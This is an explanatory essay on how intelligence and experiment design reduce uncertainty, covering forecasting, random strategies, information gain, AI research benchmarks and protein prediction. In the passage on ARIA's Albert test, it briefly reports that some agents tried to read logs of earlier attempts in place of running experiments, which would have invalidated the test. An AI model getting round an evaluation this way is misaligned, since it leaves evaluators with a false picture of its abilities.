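Sometimes no public forecast can be accurate, because people's response to it changes the odds. Suppose a region has an 80 percent chance of a food shortage without aid and a 10 percent chance with it, and an aid agency sends food only if the published chance is above 50 percent. Any forecast above 50 percent lowers the true chance to 10 percent, and any other forecast leaves it at 80 percent. Even a forecaster who knew everything about the harvest and the agency could not publish an accurate forecast, although a private one could be accurate.

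In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that this problem disappears if people's reactions change gradually with the forecast, without sudden jumps. Suppose the agency sends more food the higher the published chance, so that the true chance is

80% − 0.7 × (published chance).

A forecast of 47 percent then comes true, because 80 − 0.7 × 47 is about 47. To find this number, a forecaster has to know how the agency will react and do some calculation, so a more intelligent forecaster could have an advantage.

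Sometimes any of several different forecasts would be accurate if people believed it. If experts put a bank's chance of failure at 2 percent, its customers may leave their money in, and the chance really will be about 2 percent. If they say that failure is certain, the customers may all withdraw their money, and the bank will fail. A forecaster whom everyone trusts can choose between these outcomes. Its record would then be perfect partly because it was controlling events, so it would be a poor measure of how predictable they were.

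Lundberg and colleagues advise people who use predictions to care less about accuracy and more about whether their decisions lead to better outcomes. If a warning of a food shortage leads people to prevent it, the forecast will look wrong even though the warning was useful.

### Opponents who choose at random

People can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If you choose heads 60 percent of the time, an opponent who wants to match you can always play heads and win 60 percent of the rounds. But if you choose by tossing a fair coin, your opponent will win half the rounds on average, no matter how intelligent they are or how much they know about you.

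People who try to choose randomly without a coin usually do it badly, often by switching between heads and tails too often. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a simple machine that looked for patterns in its opponents' choices, and it won about 53 percent of nearly 10,000 rounds. A modern AI could probably do better against people who rely on instinct, but not against people who toss a coin.

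When the stakes are unequal, the best strategy is still random but no longer 50/50. Suppose an attacker can strike either a harbour or a depot, and the defender can protect only one. The defender loses 3 units if the attacker strikes an unprotected harbour, 1 unit if the attacker strikes an unprotected depot, and nothing if the target is protected. The attacker's best strategy is to strike the harbour a quarter of the time. The defender then loses an average of ¾ × 1 = 0.75 units when protecting the harbour and ¼ × 3 = 0.75 when protecting the depot, and so gains nothing by favouring either.

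A very intelligent defender could work out these odds without any spies. That would reduce the uncertainty about the target from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, but no further thinking would reveal where the next attack will come. The defender's best strategy is also to choose at random, protecting the harbour three-quarters of the time, which keeps the average loss at 0.75 whatever the attacker does.

This protection depends on the source of randomness. If the attacker uses a pseudorandom generator, the defender could in principle work out its seed and so predict the target. Bits from a quantum device have no seed, so the defender would have to find out the target after the attacker had chosen it, perhaps by intercepting the order.

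## Choosing better observations and experiments

Reducing many uncertainties about the world requires new observations, but a more intelligent investigator may need far fewer. For example, nobody can deduce which target a random attacker has picked, but a defender can work out which messages to intercept.

### One faulty part among 1,000

Suppose a signal should pass through a chain of 1,000 parts, but one broken part is blocking it. Every part is equally likely to be the broken one. A technician who tests the parts one at a time will need about 500 tests on average.

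A better technician first checks whether the signal is still present after part 500. If it is, the fault is in the second half of the chain. If not, it is in the first half. Halving the remaining parts each time finds the fault in at most 10 tests, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

If a fault is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 places, its location has log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits of uncertainty. A test with only two possible results removes at most 1 bit on average, so any strategy that uses such tests needs almost 10 of them on average to be sure of locating the fault. Without any test, even the most intelligent technician can only guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

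Existing records can replace some of the tests. If a repair log shows that half of all past faults were in the first ten parts, the uncertainty is only 7.6 bits. A technician who starts by checking the signal after part 10 will then need about eight tests on average. Unreliable instruments increase the number of tests needed. A reading that is right only 90 percent of the time gives at most 0.53 bits, so the technician would need at least about 19 readings to be nearly certain.

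### Expected information gain

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a general rule for experiments whose purpose is "to gain knowledge about the world" rather than to reach a decision. Nobody knows the result of an experiment in advance, so the investigator considers every possible result and averages the uncertainty that would remain:

expected information gain = *H*(before) − E[*H*(after)].

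Here *H* is the entropy of whatever the investigator wants to know. The best experiment is the one with the highest expected gain. For the technician's first test, the choices include:

| First test | Chance that the fault is in the tested parts | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Test part 1 alone | 0.1% | 0.011 |
| Check the signal after part 100 | 10% | 0.47 |
| Check the signal after part 500 | 50% | 1 |

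According to *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022), choosing the experiment with the highest expected information gain is the dominant rule for adaptive experiments in many fields, particularly the behavioral sciences. The BALD score is a version of this rule for choosing training examples.

An adaptive experiment uses each result to choose the next step. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) says this usually works better than fixing every step in advance. If the technician had to choose all ten places to check the signal before seeing any results, the checks would divide the chain into 11 sections and leave about 91 suspect parts.

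The rule has two weaknesses. One is that it can take a great deal of computation, because the investigator has to work out what they would believe after each of many possible results. For most problems, the traditional method needs about 1,000 times as much computation to cut the typical error in its estimate to a tenth, though Rainforth and colleagues describe newer methods that are more efficient. Choosing an observation therefore involves computational uncertainty, which a more capable reasoner could reduce before observing anything.

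The other weakness is that the investigator's assumptions may be wrong. If the problem is a loose connection that comes and goes, the signal may get through during a test, and the technician would then search the wrong half of the chain. After ten tests, the technician would confidently replace a working part. Rainforth and colleagues advise that rules of thumb can be better when nobody can build an accurate model of the experiment.

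### When to stop looking

An investigator can use information gain to choose which observation to make next, but needs the value of information to decide whether that observation is worth making. The value of information is the amount by which an observation is expected to improve a decision. The observation is worth making if this improvement outweighs the time, money and other resources it takes.

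Suppose each test of the chain costs $30 and each new part costs $5. With 16 suspect parts left, one more test avoids replacing 8 parts and saves $40, but with 8 left it saves only $20. The technician should therefore stop after seven tests and replace all 8 remaining parts, for a total of $250. Finding the exact part would take three more tests and bring the total to $305.

The eighth test would have provided a full bit of information, as the first did, but it would have cost more than that bit was worth. If the owner were going to replace the whole chain anyway, even a free test would have no value, because no result would change the decision.

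### How well AI systems choose experiments

AI researchers use much of their computing power for experiments, so choosing better ones gives them more results from the same hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill in *TasteVal* on eight problems from AI research. They keep the problems secret, but published a similar one as an example. In it, the researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of text in nine languages, from a pool of about 5 billion, to train a small language model.

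The AI model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results. In every run, the same second AI system writes and runs the code, so that programming skill should not affect the score. Each attempt has 40 hours on one H100, a chip used for training AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same budget and the same coding system but could not use AI to plan or interpret their experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best of their attempts became the standard for it.

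If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and a model reaches it in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested, with an average efficiency of 2.3 times the experts'. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differed greatly between problems. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

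The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of accelerating. The recent improvement therefore seems to be mostly in how quickly models reach a good result, rather than in how good their best result is.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking could replace some experiments. They made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning while its experiments ran. The model began writing down numerical predictions and specifying which early results would make it cancel an experiment. Its efficiency rose by 38 percent, but the confidence interval includes zero improvement.

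These problems are easier than most research in one important way, because the researcher can quickly get a reliable score for every attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, two models' efficiency fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas. Some adapted known methods, but none contained a component missing from the existing literature, and neither did the human experts' submissions.

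Nor does the test cover choosing which problem to study. Other evidence suggests that models are weaker at this:

- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.
- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their research proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on specific approaches.

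*IdeaTaste* measures agreement with people, so it would count a good idea as a failure if human researchers had overlooked it. People also disagree with each other. Anthropic collected experienced researchers' choices between 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and estimated that other researchers would agree with those choices only 77 percent of the time. Agreement with people is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could choose better problems than people do.

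### Finding planted rules in invented worlds

A model may choose good experiments because it has read about similar ones. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a test designed to prevent this. ARIA built five simulated worlds for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each follows about five rules that do not hold on Earth. ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data.

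An AI system called Albert uses three to six simulated instruments to explore each world. One part of Albert proposes hypotheses and experiments, another chooses which to test, and a third carries out the experiment. They repeat this until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours pass. ARIA ran Albert with different language models, gave each model three attempts per world, and counted only the best attempt.

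With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the cause-and-effect world. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found only two of the chemistry rules but all of the cause-and-effect rules. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and each of those worlds had rules that no model found.

Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months. But ARIA did not penalize wrong rules, so a model could gain by listing many guesses. Counting only the best of three attempts also makes the models look more reliable than they are. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments. ARIA cut off their access because, although reading logs is a sensible way to gather information, it would have invalidated the test.

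In a second test, Albert had to find a good mixture of 40 ingredients. Each experiment lowered its score, so it also had to judge when another was no longer worth running. ARIA ran 50 attempts with each model and each version of Albert. Letting Albert write its own optimisation programs, or remember good strategies from earlier attempts, helped surprisingly little. Albert sometimes wrote a useful program, but at other times it spent most of the run debugging one.

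### What a simulation can replace

A simulation calculates the consequences of the laws programmed into it. If those laws are correct and complete, it can replace many measurements. Car makers, for example, can simulate thousands of crashes before they build a car.

A simulation cannot reveal a law that nobody put into it. A program based on Newton's laws would get Mercury's orbit wrong by 43 arcseconds a century no matter how precise its arithmetic was, and only a comparison with the real planet would expose the error. Albert could learn new rules from a simulation only because ARIA had written those rules into it.

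Measurement and calculation can substitute for each other in finding a protein's structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for many proteins the amino acid sequence largely determines that shape. Physicists know the laws that govern the atoms, so much of the uncertainty about the shape is computational. In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a specially built supercomputer to simulate the folding of 12 small proteins, atom by atom. Such simulations would take far too long for most larger proteins.

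In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 produced predictions of many protein structures that were almost as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured, mostly with X-rays, and collected in a public database since 1971. AlphaFold also compares a protein with related proteins from other species. Amino acids that touch each other in the folded protein tend to change together as it evolves, so these linked changes help reveal its shape. In 2021, John Jumper and colleagues reported that accuracy fell substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences were available.

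AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million structures, over a thousand for every measured structure in its training data. AlphaFold needed decades of measurements, but a far more intelligent AI might instead find a fast way to calculate a protein's shape from its sequence and the laws of physics. It would still have to observe anything that these do not determine, such as which other molecules surround the protein in a living cell.

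### The noisy television

An investigator can also waste observations by mistaking randomness for something they could learn. Some AI agents explore by seeking out whatever they predict badly, on the theory that a wrong prediction means there is something to learn. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put such an agent in a simulated maze with a television that showed a random picture whenever the agent changed the channel. The agent took far longer to learn the way to its goal than without the television, because it could never predict the next picture.

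Expected information gain avoids this trap. Like BALD, it leaves out any uncertainty that would remain even for someone who already knew the answer to the investigator's question:

expected information gain = *H*(result) − E[*H*(result | truth)].

If the television picks one of 16 pictures at random, the agent faces 4 bits of uncertainty each time. Someone who knew exactly how the television worked would face the same 4 bits, so the information gain from watching is zero. If a closed door is equally likely to lead to either of two rooms, the agent faces only 1 bit of uncertainty, but it gains that whole bit by opening the door.

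When the second term is the same for every experiment, the investigator can choose the experiment whose result is hardest to predict. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) calls this maximum entropy sampling. The agent in the maze was in effect using this method where it does not apply.

In practice, an agent doesn't know how random the television is and has to estimate it. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improving its predictions rather than for predicting badly. Such an agent soon stops watching random pictures. But it would also stop watching a pattern it can't yet learn, such as the rows produced by rule 30. Those rows looked like noise to a neural network, although a simple program could calculate them.

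In 1961 Edward Ohm, an engineer at Bell Labs, found about 3 degrees more radio noise in an antenna than its known sources explained. The excess was within the margin of error, so he had no strong reason to investigate it. A few years later Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson measured the noise from the same antenna more carefully and found an excess of 3.5 degrees that was the same in every direction and every season. This excess was radiation left over from the early universe. Ohm could not have established this by thinking harder about his own readings, but a theorist who expected such radiation could have told him that a better measurement was worth making.

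Researchers usually distinguish a real effect from noise by repeating the experiment. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so it risked building on improvements that were due only to luck.

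Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They estimated the irreducible error by running 24 of the experiments nine times each. On their scale, predicting that the previous score would repeat gave an error of 0.61, and even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models closed about half of this gap. In principle, better predictions could close the rest and make some experiments unnecessary.

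### How much faster intelligence could make discovery

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lists five things that could limit what greater intelligence achieves:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments on them take time.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have many clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
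- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **People.** Laws, habits and clinical trials slow the use of new inventions.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei thinks an intelligent system could, over time, find ways around many of these limits, for instance by designing laboratory experiments that replace slower ones on live animals. He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. One reason is that some discoveries have come long after the observations they required. Scientists knew about repeated DNA sequences in bacteria in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn them into the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

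Others expect faster progress. In an online discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader objects that, for most of the bottlenecks, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that they can't be sped up or avoided. That is a fair criticism of any fixed estimate. But even if some bottlenecks can be avoided, the slowest remaining one still limits the rate of progress.

An AI that designed much better drugs could show with far less data that they work. Suppose half of patients recover without treatment. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group if the drug raises this to 55 percent, but only 17 if the drug raises it to 90 percent. Researchers would still have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that harms 1 patient in 1,000, unless they could predict the side effect in some other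 way.

The case for much faster progress is stronger in AI research, where an experiment may take hours and needs only computers. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of how quickly AI models are improving into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes the trend from their eight small problems will continue and also applies to research at the largest scale.

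*Research is exploration* argues that good judgement about experiments comes from seeing how earlier experiments turned out, and that it becomes outdated as a field moves into new territory. If so, an AI researcher with excellent judgement would still have to run many experiments to keep that judgement up to date.

Finding out what a drug does to people after five years takes five years, unless researchers know an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome. To show that a sign is reliable, they usually need records that follow earlier patients for that long. Hospitals may already have such records for an existing type of drug, and a more intelligent AI might find the sign in them, but there may be none for a completely new type.
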